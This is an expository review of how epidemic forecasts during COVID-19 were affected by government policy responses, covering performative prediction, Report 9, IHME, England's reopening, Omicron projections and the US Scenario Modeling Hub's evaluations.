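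Language models can also represent behaviour. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, gave three of them French people's pre-pandemic diaries of their daily contacts. For each week, the models predicted which of those contacts would still take place, given the current rules and the state of the epidemic. An ordinary transmission model used these predictions to project hospital admissions, which the language model then received as input for the following week. For the first lockdown, the language models estimated an average of between 3.2 and 3.7 contacts a day, down from 12.7, compared with an estimate of 3.4 from mobility data.

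Mao and colleagues then made four-week forecasts from 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020. The average weighted interval score was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for a version that used mobility data and held the latest contacts fixed. One reason for caution is that these language models were trained on text written long after 2020, much of it about the pandemic, so their forecasts may draw on information about how France's second wave went even when later data are withheld.

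The largest errors were in forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before France's second lockdown. The system assumed that the existing rules would continue, so it projected about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many contacts as it estimated later using the actual rules. It could predict how people would react to rising infections under the current rules, but it could not predict that the government would change them.

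## Policy that responds to the epidemic and to the forecast

The French forecasts of October 2020 went wrong because the government saw infections rising and changed the rules. This is an example of policy feedback, in which later policy depends on the outcome that earlier policy aimed to change.

A self-altering forecast changes the outcome it predicts by being published. An unpublished forecast of hospital admissions can't do this, but policy feedback can still make it wrong, because the government will react to the admissions themselves. The modeller therefore has to estimate how the government usually reacts to admissions. If she publishes the forecast, she also has to know how the government will react to it, and sometimes any forecast she could publish would cause a reaction that makes it wrong.

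### A forecast that can't come true

Suppose hospitals will need 10,000 beds at the peak if the government does nothing and 4,000 if it acts. The government acts if the published forecast is above 6,000.

| Published forecast | Government | Beds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | does nothing | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | does nothing | 10,000 |
| 6,001 | acts | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | acts | 4,000 |

Every possible forecast is wrong by more than 2,000 beds. A forecaster minimizes her error by publishing 6,001, a number she can't believe, because it is just high enough to trigger the action.

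Giving probabilities doesn't help if the government acts whenever the average of her distribution is above 6,000. Her forecast then determines whether the government acts, and therefore whether the outcome is 4,000 or 10,000. If she puts all the probability on one of them, she causes the other.

Real governments are less mechanical. Suppose instead that the chance of action rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 4,000 to 1 at a forecast of 10,000. If F is the forecast, the average number of beds needed is

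10,000 − 6,000 × (F − 4,000) / 6,000 = 14,000 − F

This equals F only when F is 7,000. The government then acts half the time, and the forecast is right on average over many epidemics. But hospitals never need 7,000 beds in any one epidemic. They need either 4,000 or 10,000, so an honest forecaster would do better to give those two outcomes equal chances.

A forecaster can keep the government's response from making a forecast wrong by giving two conditional forecasts, such as 10,000 hospital beds if the government does nothing and 4,000 if it acts. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare still needs to know how likely the government is to act. The public can also respond to the forecasts. If a headline about 10,000 beds frightens people into staying at home, hospitals might need only 8,000 even if the government does nothing.

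### Lucas and performative prediction

Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in economics in 1976. He argued that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend partly on what they expect policymakers to do. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Some economists inferred that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but the extra jobs disappear once workers and firms expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices.

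Epidemic models contain relations of the same kind. Suppose a modeller estimates how much people cut their contacts for each hundred daily deaths. The people in her data expected the government to step in if the epidemic got bad enough. If the government announced that it would never lock down again, they might react differently to the same number of deaths.

Lucas was concerned with reactions to policy, while *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) deals with reactions to the prediction itself. In its example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it estimates a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, covers both self-fulfilling predictions like this one and predictions that make themselves inaccurate, as in the hospital example.

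Perdomo and colleagues distinguish between stable and optimal forecasts. A forecast is *stable* if it is the best one for the outcomes that follow when people act on it. It is *optimal* if it has the smallest expected error after allowing for its own influence. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch between forecast and chance adds. A forecaster scored on accuracy alone would therefore have an incentive to give the higher forecast.

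Their main result concerns a forecaster who repeatedly corrects her forecasts to fit the latest outcomes. With a suitable measure of error, her forecasts converge on a stable one if a small change in the forecast causes a small enough change in the outcome. In the hospital example with the evenly rising chance of action, that condition narrowly fails. A forecast of 7,500 leads to an average of 6,500, a forecast of 6,500 leads to 7,500, and the forecasts alternate between the two for ever. If the government were half as responsive, the forecasts would go from 7,500 to 6,750 to 7,125 and converge on 7,000. With the sharp threshold at 6,000, no stable forecast exists, because one more bed in the forecast can change demand by 6,000.

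*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it gives rise to cannot refute. The forecast of 7,000 beds meets this modest standard. Stability also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. A minister would much rather have a forecast of disaster that proves false because she acted on it than a stable one that comes true.

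The theory also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same distribution of outcomes, but governments did not respond to forecasts that consistently during the pandemic. In March 2020 a projection of overwhelmed hospitals helped push the British government to impose new restrictions within days, but in December 2021 similar warnings did not lead it to tighten the rules further.

### Report 9

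Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College published the March projection, usually known as Report 9, on 16 March 2020. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), they simulated individual people in Great Britain and the United States who met at home, school, work and elsewhere. They assumed a basic reproduction number of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% among infected people. They projected that if governments did nothing and nobody became more careful, 81% of people would catch the virus and 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

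Nobody can check these projections against actual deaths, because they assumed no control measures and no voluntary changes in behaviour, and both occurred. Ferguson and colleagues called this assumption "unlikely" when they stated it, and they wrote elsewhere in the report that people would very probably change their behaviour without orders. Sweden's first wave suggests that voluntary changes alone would have kept deaths in Great Britain far below 510,000.

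The projection that mattered more for policy was for the best package of measures short of stopping the epidemic: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others. Ferguson and colleagues found that this package would halve the deaths, but that about 250,000 people would still die in Great Britain and patients would need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. The BMJ reported that this modelling, with a figure of 260,000 deaths, had forced the government to change its plan. The prime minister told everyone to stop non-essential contact, so the plan behind the 260,000 figure was never carried through, and the deaths it would have caused can't be counted.

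It is harder to say how much of the change the forecast caused. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and the UK had doubled the estimated need for intensive care. A government watching Italian hospitals might have changed course without a model, though perhaps a little later.

Report 9 did contain a testable assumption, and it was wrong. An R of 2.4 with the report's average of 6.5 days between infections makes cases double about every five days. Pellis and colleagues found that cases in Europe were doubling every three days. Ferguson and colleagues had matched their simulation to the deaths recorded by 14 March, among people infected about three weeks earlier. Over three weeks, infections grow 18-fold if they double every five days and 128-fold if they double every three, so the simulation could have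 underestimated current infections about sevenfold. The error was in the assumed speed of the virus's spread, and it made the situation look less urgent than it was.

### IHME and the reopening of American states

The White House used forecasts from IHME, a University of Washington institute. IHME's model first appeared on 26 March to estimate hospital demand. In late April it projected 74,000 American deaths by early August, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Coronavirus model cited by White House now predicts nearly 135,000 US deaths* (2020). On 4 May, IHME (2020) raised this to 134,475, with a range from 95,092 to 242,890.

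KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions* reports that the institute's director, Christopher Murray, blamed the rise mainly on the "premature relaxation of social distancing" in many states. IHME expected 31 states to have eased their restrictions by 11 May. By his account, the April projection was wrong mainly because states changed their policies.

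But the institute had also replaced its model that day. The new version simulated transmission, so it could predict a resurgence after states lifted their orders. The institute had not yet applied the new model to Europe, so its projections there give some idea of how much the number might have risen anyway. They rose by between 10% (Spain) and 50% (the UK), compared with 82% for the United States. New data probably account for part of the American increase, and the rest comes from some mixture of reopening and the new model's ability to take it into account.

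Even the new version assumed that the remaining mandates would stay in force until infections were very low. It allowed for the reopenings that states had announced, but not for later ones or for new restrictions. Six days later the projection had risen further to 137,184, and IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020) attributed this mainly to phone data showing that people were moving around more. Reported deaths passed 150,000 at the end of July, above the May medians but well inside the ranges.

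The daily forecasts did less well than that national total suggests. *Learning as We Go* (2020) treated the model as a black box and compared its projected daily deaths with those each state reported. Successive updates did not make the central forecasts more accurate. The May version's intervals were narrower and contained the reported deaths less often.

### England's reopening in 2021

England left its third lockdown in four steps between March and July 2021, during the vaccination campaign. Before each step, three university groups projected the effect on hospitals. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the six sets of projections by their own group at Warwick.

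The fourth step would have removed all legal limits on social contact on 21 June. By then the Delta variant was spreading, and Keeling and colleagues later estimated that it was 67% more transmissible than the earlier Alpha variant. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* projected in June that going ahead on time would cause a large third wave and that a month's delay would substantially reduce it. The government delayed the step until 19 July, so the projections for a June reopening can't be checked either.

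The projections for July can be checked against what happened, because the government did then lift the limits. A critic with a rival model wrote in The Spectator that the official scenarios ranged from at least 1,000 hospital admissions a day to 7,000, while the real peak was 900, on 8 September. His own model had forecast a peak of 908 on 20 August, which was close in height but 19 days early. One peak is little evidence that his method was generally better.

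Keeling and colleagues trace the errors of the summer mostly to behaviour. They inferred from the epidemic how cautious people had been in each week, and compared this with what they had assumed:

- Early on, they assumed that people would return to more normal mixing as soon as the law allowed it. In fact people reacted quickly when the government imposed restrictions and slowly when it lifted them.
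- News of the Delta variant made people more careful in June, when the model had them relaxing.
- The European football championship brought a burst of mixing in late June and early July.
- So many people then received alerts from the contact-tracing app telling them to isolate that newspapers called it the "pingdemic", and infections fell quickly.

The other source of error was the central assumptions about vaccine protection, which were somewhat pessimistic. Small differences in protection matter a great deal in a largely vaccinated country. If a vaccine prevents 99% of deaths instead of 98%, half as many vaccinated people die. Keeling and colleagues found that the data stayed within the 95% interval until September for the June projections that used their optimistic vaccine assumptions and the true reopening date.

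Errors also partly offset each other. In May the group assumed people would be far less cautious than they were, which should have made its projections too high, but it had also left out the Delta variant, and actual admissions were above its median projection. Comparing projected and actual admissions would have shown only a modest error, even though the group had made two large ones.

The group argues that its projections are "what if" scenarios, and that the data generally fell within their intervals until September 2021. The second point is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intervals were wide and the July document combined those from seven assumptions about behaviour, so most plausible outcomes that summer would have fallen inside. Keeling and colleagues also chose not to do a formal statistical comparison. They do accept that a projection has to be broadly consistent with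 what happens if planners are to use it, which is a fairer test than whether every assumption held.

### Omicron in December 2021

The Omicron projections were also conditional on policy. By mid-December, England had only the light rules that the government called Plan B. SPI-M-O (2021), the modelling subgroup of the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, attached a standing note to its routine projections that they were "not forecasts or predictions" and did not account for future policy. The projections of 2 December also left out Omicron.

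Two weeks later the advice was much firmer. On 15 December, SPI-M-O wrote that England would very probably have between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year, many of them from infections that had already happened. SAGE advised, in a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), that modelling suggested a peak of at least 3,000 admissions a day without measures beyond Plan B. The chairs of SPI-M-O gave a range of 3,000 to 9,000 for the peak even if the variant was intrinsically mild. The government did not go beyond Plan B, and daily admissions in England stayed below 3,000 that winter.

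Most of this error came from uncertainty about how severe Omicron was. The University of Warwick's *Warwick Omicron Modelling* found that Omicron's severity relative to Delta affected the results more than anything else, because it scaled every total up or down. The Welsh Government's *Technical advisory group policy modelling update 11 January 2022* (2022) describes modelling from 17 December 2021 that assumed either 2.5% or 1% of cases would need hospital treatment, a 2.5-fold difference in admissions for the same number of cases. Five days later the modellers were concentrating on the lower value, because evidence had arrived that Omicron was milder.

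Changes in behaviour also made a difference. Keeling and colleagues inferred a marked rise in caution over Christmas and the New Year, with no new law requiring it. SPI-M-O had tried to allow for this with a scenario in which people cut their mixing by half as much as they would under a return to the stricter rules of that spring, but called it "illustrative only". Some of the caution may have come from the projections themselves, which were widely reported. If so, the projections were self-altering by influencing the public, even though ministers did not act on them. Cases were also rising steeply that month, so the effect of the projections can't be separated from the effect of the rising cases.

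Six of the modellers defended their work in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021). They wrote that the groups had covered a wide range of possibilities, some with a milder variant, and couldn't tell which were more likely. Severity was hard to judge from South African hospitals, where many patients had some immunity from earlier COVID-19 infections. They added that policymakers would rather have uncertain results now than precise ones weeks later, when it might be too late to act.

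This is a good defence of producing the scenarios, but a less convincing one of how advisers summarised them. "At least 3,000" is a prediction, and a minister who read it would reasonably have thought a lower peak was unlikely. If the modellers could not say which scenarios were more probable, the lowest scenario was not a lower limit on the peak.

### Forecasting the policy itself

A forecaster who can't assume a policy can try to predict it. On 29 March 2020 Metaculus opened a series of questions about when various countries would ease or end their restrictions. Anthony (2020) announced in *The pandemic lockdown series* that the COVID-19 Forecasting Project at the University of Oxford, also known as Epidemic Forecasting, would use the answers in its public simulations. This was a sensible division of labour, with the crowd predicting when policy would change and the model estimating the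 effect on infections.

The accuracy of the crowd's dates is unknown. The series had 12 questions, but none of the 75 players ranked on Metaculus's contest page had more than four scored. The page gives only points that compare players with one another. These ranged from 230 to −328, so some players forecast better than others, but the points don't show whether anyone forecast accurately.

Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records, whom it calls superforecasters. Its *COVID-19* (2022) reviews the forecasts on nine questions about a return to normal life, such as when New York's schools would resume in-person lessons and when Disney World would reopen. Eight of the nine had Brier scores under 0.2, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The forecast for the New York schools scored 0.007.

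The worst score, 0.298, was for the date when German football would next admit the public. From early July the superforecasters favoured the right answer. In mid-August Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out a return of spectators, and the health ministers agreed to keep them out until at least the end of October. The forecasters then moved away from the right answer. The government's announcement was a poor guide to what would happen five weeks later, as fans were back in the stadiums by 19 September.

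These scores come from the company itself and cover nine of the more than 40 COVID-19 questions it asked. Several questions concerned the decisions of businesses and sports leagues, for which the money at stake was a useful clue. The scores give some reason to think that skilled forecasters can predict when a restriction will end, but little evidence on whether they can predict when a government will impose one.

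Some modellers put the government's response into the model. Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020), in *From predictions to prescriptions*, did this in DELPHI, which they fitted separately to each US state. DELPHI multiplies the infection rate by a factor that depends on the date t:

γ(t) = (2/π) × arctan(−(t − t₀)/k) + 1

The factor starts near 2, passes 1 on day t₀ and falls towards 0 without ever rising. If k is ten days, it is 1.5 ten days before t₀, 0.5 ten days after and 0.13 fifty days after. This curve represents a society that carries on almost as usual, then changes its behaviour sharply, then has little left to change. The factor covers people's own caution as well as government orders. DELPHI includes a response to the epidemic but no policy feedback, because the factor depends on the date and not on the number of cases.

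Bertsimas and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data up to 27 April and forecasting 28 April to 12 May. The median state had an average error of 8.5% for cases and 7.8% for deaths. One tenth of states had errors above 16.7% for cases, and one tenth had errors above 25.1% for deaths. They also report that on 3 April, when the United States had fewer than 300,000 cases, the model predicted 1.2 to 1.4 million by mid-May, which proved accurate.

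The percentages make the model look somewhat more accurate than it was, because they are errors in cumulative case counts. If a state had 10,000 cases on 27 April and 13,000 on 12 May, an error of 8.5% in the final total would be about 1,100 cases, more than a third of the new ones. The test also came too early to show much about reopening. To project the effects of reopening, Bertsimas and colleagues estimated the average value of the factor under each of seven combinations of restrictions and moved a state from one value to another. They projected that lifting all restrictions in New York on 12 May could raise total cases by up to 25% by September. This method treats the differences between the averages as causal effects, so it is subject to the same confounding as other estimates from that spring.

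Few models included true feedback. Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2022), in *Current Implicit Policies May Not Eradicate COVID-19*, counted only one death-forecasting model that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse. In their own model, which has three fitted numbers, people and governments together tighten or loosen their precautions each week according to how many cases there are and how fast cases are rising. They compare this to driving with the accelerator and the brake, because the reaction changes the rate of spread gradually instead of setting it directly.

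Jadbabaie and colleagues' model explained 94.9% of the variation in US cases one week ahead, compared with 94.2% for the combined forecast that the CDC used, and it did better in 32 of the 50 states. These results used case counts that health departments had since revised, and accuracy fell slightly when the model used only the figures available at the time. Even a forecast of no change would explain much of the variation over one week. Because the model's three numbers describe governments and the public together, it can't predict what would happen if only the government behaved differently.

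### A rule and a single act

Forecasting is easier under a rule, such as "close schools whenever weekly admissions pass 1,000", than under a single act, such as "close schools on 1 June".

Suppose that a region has 100 admissions a week and that the epidemic is equally likely to be slow, with admissions growing by 20% a week, or fast, with admissions growing by 50%. After a closure, admissions fall by 20% a week. The government follows the rule above. In the slow epidemic, admissions reach 619 in week 10 without a closure. In the fast one, they pass 1,000 in week 6, the government closes schools, and by week 10 admissions have fallen to 467.

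| | Slow epidemic | Fast epidemic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: close above 1,000 | 619 | 467 | 543 |
| Never close | 619 | 5,767 | 3,193 |

The forecast is 467 weekly admissions if the government closes schools and 619 if it does not. The difference of 152 badly understates the effect of closing schools, because the government closes them only in the fast epidemic, where closing prevents 5,300 weekly admissions. The effect of the rule can be found by directly comparing expected admissions with and without it. The rule lowers expected weekly admissions from 3,193 to 543, and confounding doesn't affect this comparison because the government's decision is part of what the forecaster is predicting.

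The rule also narrows the range of outcomes, keeping admissions in week 10 between 467 and 619 whichever epidemic it is. Much of the uncertainty is now about whether schools will close and for how long. Because the rule depends on measured admissions, the government has no reason to react to the forecast. In the hospital example, every forecast was wrong because the rule depended on the published forecast.

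Ferguson and colleagues had modelled such rules in Report 9. An earlier paper from the same team, Imperial College London's *Timing and Triggering of NPIs* (2020), dated 5 March, had assumed restrictions of a fixed length, two months by default, while noting that in reality governments would stop when cases had fallen for some time. Report 9 let them stop and start. Social distancing and school closures began when new intensive-care cases in a week passed an "on" threshold and ended when they fell below an "off" threshold, while households with symptoms stayed at home throughout. With thresholds of 200 and 50, the simulations for Great Britain gave these results over two years:

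| Basic reproduction number | Deaths with no response | Deaths under the rule | Peak intensive-care beds | Share of time under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 14,000 | 1,900 | 57% |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 17,000 | 2,300 | 64% |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 30,000 | 3,400 | 83% |

A government that did not know the reproduction number could still expect to need fewer than the 5,000 or so intensive-care beds that hospitals could provide, but it could not know whether people would live under restrictions for a little over half the time or for more than four fifths of it.

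That robustness depended on cases doubling about every five days. Ferguson and colleagues estimated a lag of two to three weeks between a measure and its effect on hospital numbers. In that time, admissions grow between 7-fold and 18-fold if they double every five days, and between 25-fold and 128-fold if they double every three. A threshold that is safe at the slower rate would trigger measures far too late at the faster one. The estimate that an earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths, or 48%, implies that about 48,000 people died in England alone by 1 July 2020. That is twice the two-year total projected for all of Great Britain under the rule at a reproduction number of 2.4. Britain never adopted the rule, so the comparison doesn't test it directly, but faster growth probably explains much of the difference.

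Lucas's argument also applies here. Most estimates of the effect of closures come from spring 2020, when closures were new and frightening. People who know that schools will close at 1,000 admissions may become careful at 900, or hurry to see their friends before the closure begins. By the fourth closure, fewer of them may comply.

A forecast that assumes a policy rule is also only as reliable as the government's commitment to that rule. According to a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), British advisers considered a threshold of 300 patients in intensive care on 10 March 2020, when there were 17. If that number had doubled every three days, it would have reached 300 on about 22 March, the day before lockdown. But ministers had not committed to the threshold, so outside forecasters could not have relied on it.

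England's reopening in 2021 came closer to a stated rule. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* lists the four tests the government set for each step: vaccination was going well, the vaccines were keeping people out of hospital, infections did not risk overwhelming the health service, and new variants had not changed the assessment of the risks. None of the tests included a number, so someone forecasting in May whether the last step would go ahead on 21 June had to guess how ministers would judge a variant that scientists were still measuring.

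## Scenario projections that fix the policy by assumption

Even when a government hasn't committed to a rule, a modeller can set each policy it might choose in a model and project the epidemic under it. Because she sets the policy herself, a lockdown in a scenario is not evidence of how bad the outbreak is. The difference between scenarios with and without a lockdown is therefore an estimate of the lockdown's effect, without the confounding by indication that distorts conditional forecasts. But she also has to specify how much a lockdown reduces contact, and if she takes that number from the studies of spring 2020, their confounding will affect her estimate too.

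### What a hub does about disagreement over policy

A single team's projection depends heavily on that team's choices, so modelling hubs combine projections from many teams. The organisers ask every team the same question, such as how many deaths each state will have in each of the next four weeks. At the American hubs, each team answered with 23 quantiles, starting with the number that deaths had a 1% chance of falling below, then the number for a 2.5% chance, and so on up to 99%.

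The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams for forecasts and let each make its own assumptions about what governments would do. Some, like IHME, assumed existing mandates would stay in place, and few modeled how policy would respond to the epidemic. Two teams could therefore agree about how the virus spreads and still give very different forecasts. Suppose both think that R is 0.9 with an order in place and 1.2 without it, and that there are 1,000 cases a day now. For five generations of infection from now, the team that expects the order to stay forecasts 590 cases a day, and the team that expects it to end forecasts 2,490. Someone who sees just the two numbers can't tell that the teams disagree only about whether the order will stay.

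The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub removed that kind of disagreement by giving every team the same assumptions. Nearly every round had four scenarios, combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another. The rounds that began in March, April and May 2021 combined faster or slower vaccination with more or less use of non-pharmaceutical interventions. Later rounds covered new variants, waning immunity and boosters. The organisers drafted the scenarios with public health officials and revised them with the teams, who then fitted their models separately.

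For most rounds, the hub combined the models' projections with a trimmed linear pool. For any given number of deaths, the organisers took each model's probability that the outcome would be lower, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest. Suppose five of six models give a 100% chance that weekly deaths will stay below 10,000, and the sixth gives a 40% chance. The ordinary linear pool then gives a 10% chance of more than 10,000 deaths, while the trimmed pool gives a 0% chance. Trimming narrows intervals that would otherwise be too wide, but it can also remove a risk that only one model projects.

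### Short-term forecasts when restrictions tightened

Forecast hubs deal with unknown future policy mainly by not looking far ahead. If an infection takes about ten days to appear in the case counts, an order issued tomorrow affects only the last few days of a two-week forecast. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues) tested how well this works. Thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths from 12 October to 19 December 2020, as both countries tightened their restrictions. The organisers registered their evaluation plan before the first forecast and concentrated on one- and two-week forecasts because policy changes affect those least.

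Germany began a "semi-lockdown" on 2 November, closing restaurants and limiting contact between households. Cases, which had been climbing steeply, then levelled off. Many of the models, and the combined forecast, kept predicting growth and were too high in the first half of November. Bracher and colleagues point out that many teams did not represent interventions at all and let their models pick up a new trend from the data, which takes time. Forecasts made on 19 October for the following four weeks had ranged from a return to the lower levels of early autumn to exponential growth.

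The lockdown was probably not the only cause. In the week ending 7 November, case growth had already slowed more than almost any model predicted. With a ten-day delay between infection and reporting, most of that week's cases came from infections in October, before the restaurants closed. On 3 November, Germany also announced stricter testing criteria, and its public health institute later warned that the following week's figures were hard to compare with earlier ones. Voluntary caution may have contributed too.

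Knowing about the new rules seems to have helped only a little. A forecast based on human judgement, which could take the announcement into account, adapted faster than most, but so did two models that contained no information about interventions. In Poland, where the government had also tightened its rules in October and early November, forecasts were too high just after the peak, but most models had corrected this a week later.

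Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. Several models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths but only at shorter horizons for cases, which fits the long delay from infection to death. The main failure in forecasting deaths was unrelated to policy. In late November and December, German deaths rose faster than forecast because infections were still increasing among the oldest people while total infections were flat, and most models ignored age.

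Ten weeks in two countries is a small sample, and the two epidemics were not independent. Still, the November overshoot is what one would expect from models whose only information about a policy comes from its results.

### How the scenarios compared with reality

Howerton and colleagues evaluated the 14 rounds of projections that the Scenario Modeling Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round included four to nine models and covered the following 12 to 52 weeks.

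They first checked the scenarios' assumptions. The two levels of each factor, for example 70% and 80% vaccination, were usually meant to fall on either side of the true value. They could check 19 of the 28 factors against later data, and for 14 of those the true value fell between the two levels. They counted 9 of the 14 rounds in which this was so for at least one factor, though their round-by-round table shows 10.

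The evaluators could not check several factors, including all three about restrictions. They found no data on compliance with the measures or their effectiveness that matched what the scenarios had specified. The evaluation therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the assumptions on vaccines and variants, but none about whether the assumptions on restrictions were right.

New variants were the main reason the scenarios' assumptions failed. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had left out became dominant before the projections ended, on average after 22 weeks (the median was 16). The hub took an average of five weeks to publish a round after finalizing its scenarios, which used up part of that time. It never published one further round because Omicron arrived first. From 2022 the scenarios always included possible new variants that escape immunity, and Howerton and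 colleagues treated those rounds as valid until the projections ended. That was reasonable, but they had no data to test the assumed immune escape, so the later rounds could hardly fail this check.

To judge the models separately from the assumptions, they discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. For each remaining week, they kept only the scenario closest to what happened, or two scenarios when the data could not show which was closer. This left 31% of the scenario-weeks. The share would have been between 25% and 50% even if nothing unexpected had happened, because there were four scenarios and only one or two counted each week.

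The table shows how the hub's combined projection did in those weeks. The last two columns give its weighted interval score divided by that of a comparison forecast, so a ratio below 1 means the hub's projection did better.

| Outcome | Within the hub's 95% interval | Within a typical single model's | Score against "no change" | Score against four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
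| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Combining the models improved coverage. A typical model's 95% interval missed the observed value more than half the time, while the combined interval, though still too narrow, missed it about one time in five. The scenario hub's projections did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, but those forecasts used more recent data. For example, the twentieth week of a projection was compared with a forecast made only four weeks before that week.

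The hub was much worse at predicting changes in trend. Howerton and colleagues classified every two-week change as an increase, a decrease or flat, with thresholds that put about a third of observations in each class. The median projection was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It correctly projected only 24% of increases, and projected a decrease for another 23% of them.

Part of this comes from pooling the models. If one model puts the next wave in December and another puts it in February, the pooled median can stay flat through both months even though both models expect a wave. An upper quantile of the projections caught 46% of increases but also gave more false alarms. For warning of a surge, a hospital would do better to use an upper quantile than the median.

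### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

A projection can be inaccurate because its assumptions are wrong or because its model is. If the models were sound, the scenario with the most realistic assumptions should give the most accurate projection. Howerton and colleagues tested this for three outcomes in each of 14 rounds. The weeks and scenarios they had picked as closest to reality performed best in 24 of the 42 comparisons (57%). Choosing at random would also have succeeded fairly often, because two of the four scenarios counted as closest in half of the rounds.

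In the other 43%, projections with less realistic assumptions did better, so errors in the models must have offset errors in the assumptions. The Warwick group's projections for England in May 2021 had the same problem.

In the Delta rounds of summer 2021, by contrast, the assumptions looked right but the projections were the hub's worst. The scenarios put Delta's transmissibility at 20% to 60% above Alpha's in one round and 40% to 60% above it in the next, and these ranges included most later estimates. Even under the pessimistic scenarios, the projections of cases, admissions and deaths were too low. Howerton and colleagues suggest that protection from vaccines waned faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people became less careful during the quiet early summer. The assumptions may not have been entirely right, since Keeling and colleagues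 estimated a 67% advantage for Delta in England, above the top of both ranges.

For the first Omicron wave, everything that could be checked fell within the scenarios' ranges. The projections were accurate, and did better than the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Howerton and colleagues attribute this partly to early data from South Africa and partly to stable behaviour that winter. The next round, on waning immunity, did poorly even though its assumptions agreed with later research. The scenarios fixed how long immunity lasted on average and how far it could fall, but not the path of its decline, so teams following the same scenario could model waning differently. Some models were very sensitive to that path.

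Choosing the closest scenario afterwards also involves judgement. *Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by combining the four scenarios into one projection, taking the median of each quantile across them. Over ten rounds, the combined projection was well calibrated except in the two Delta rounds. In each round, it scored between 2% better and 25% worse than the best single scenario, which is respectable because nobody knows beforehand which scenario will be best.

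This method combines scenarios into a forecast, which suits factors nobody controls, such as how easily a variant spreads, but not policy options. If two scenarios include a vaccination campaign and two leave it out, the combined projection describes something like half a campaign. Bay and colleagues themselves advise leaving out scenarios that exist only to compare policies.

### The difference between two scenarios goes unscored

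Like the scores for the Georgia forecasts, these scores compare a projection with the one future that occurred. A minister deciding on a booster campaign needs to know how outcomes would differ between two scenarios, and Howerton and colleagues say they did not assess this. The hub's projections still directly informed the US decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022.

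Scoring only the scenario that occurs can even favor the model that is less useful for choosing a policy. Suppose a campaign would cut weekly admissions from 20,000 to 10,000. One model projects 40,000 without the campaign and 20,000 with it. Another projects 10,000 either way. If the campaign goes ahead, the second model gets a perfect score and the first is off by a factor of two, even though the first correctly projected that the campaign would halve admissions. A policymaker relying on the second model would have seen no reason to run the campaign.

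### Ranking options and sizing them

Many modellers reply that decision-makers mostly need to know which option is best, and that models are better at identifying it than at predicting totals. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* cites two precedents. Models of Ebola produced very different totals but largely similar estimates of the relative effects of control strategies. In outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease, the relative merits of the options became clear fairly early, while projected totals still varied widely.

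The main COVID-19 evidence comes from *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023). The study described a typical American county of about 100,000 people that had been closed until 15 May 2020, with 180 reported cases and six deaths. Sixteen groups used 17 models to project the next six months under four strategies for nonessential workplaces, with schools closed throughout. The organisers averaged the groups' projected distributions, weighting each group equally.

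| Strategy | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when daily cases fall to 5% of their peak | about 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

The individual models disagreed widely about the totals, including infections under immediate reopening, yet every model ranked immediate reopening worst. Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings, given how little anyone knew at the time about how well closures worked.

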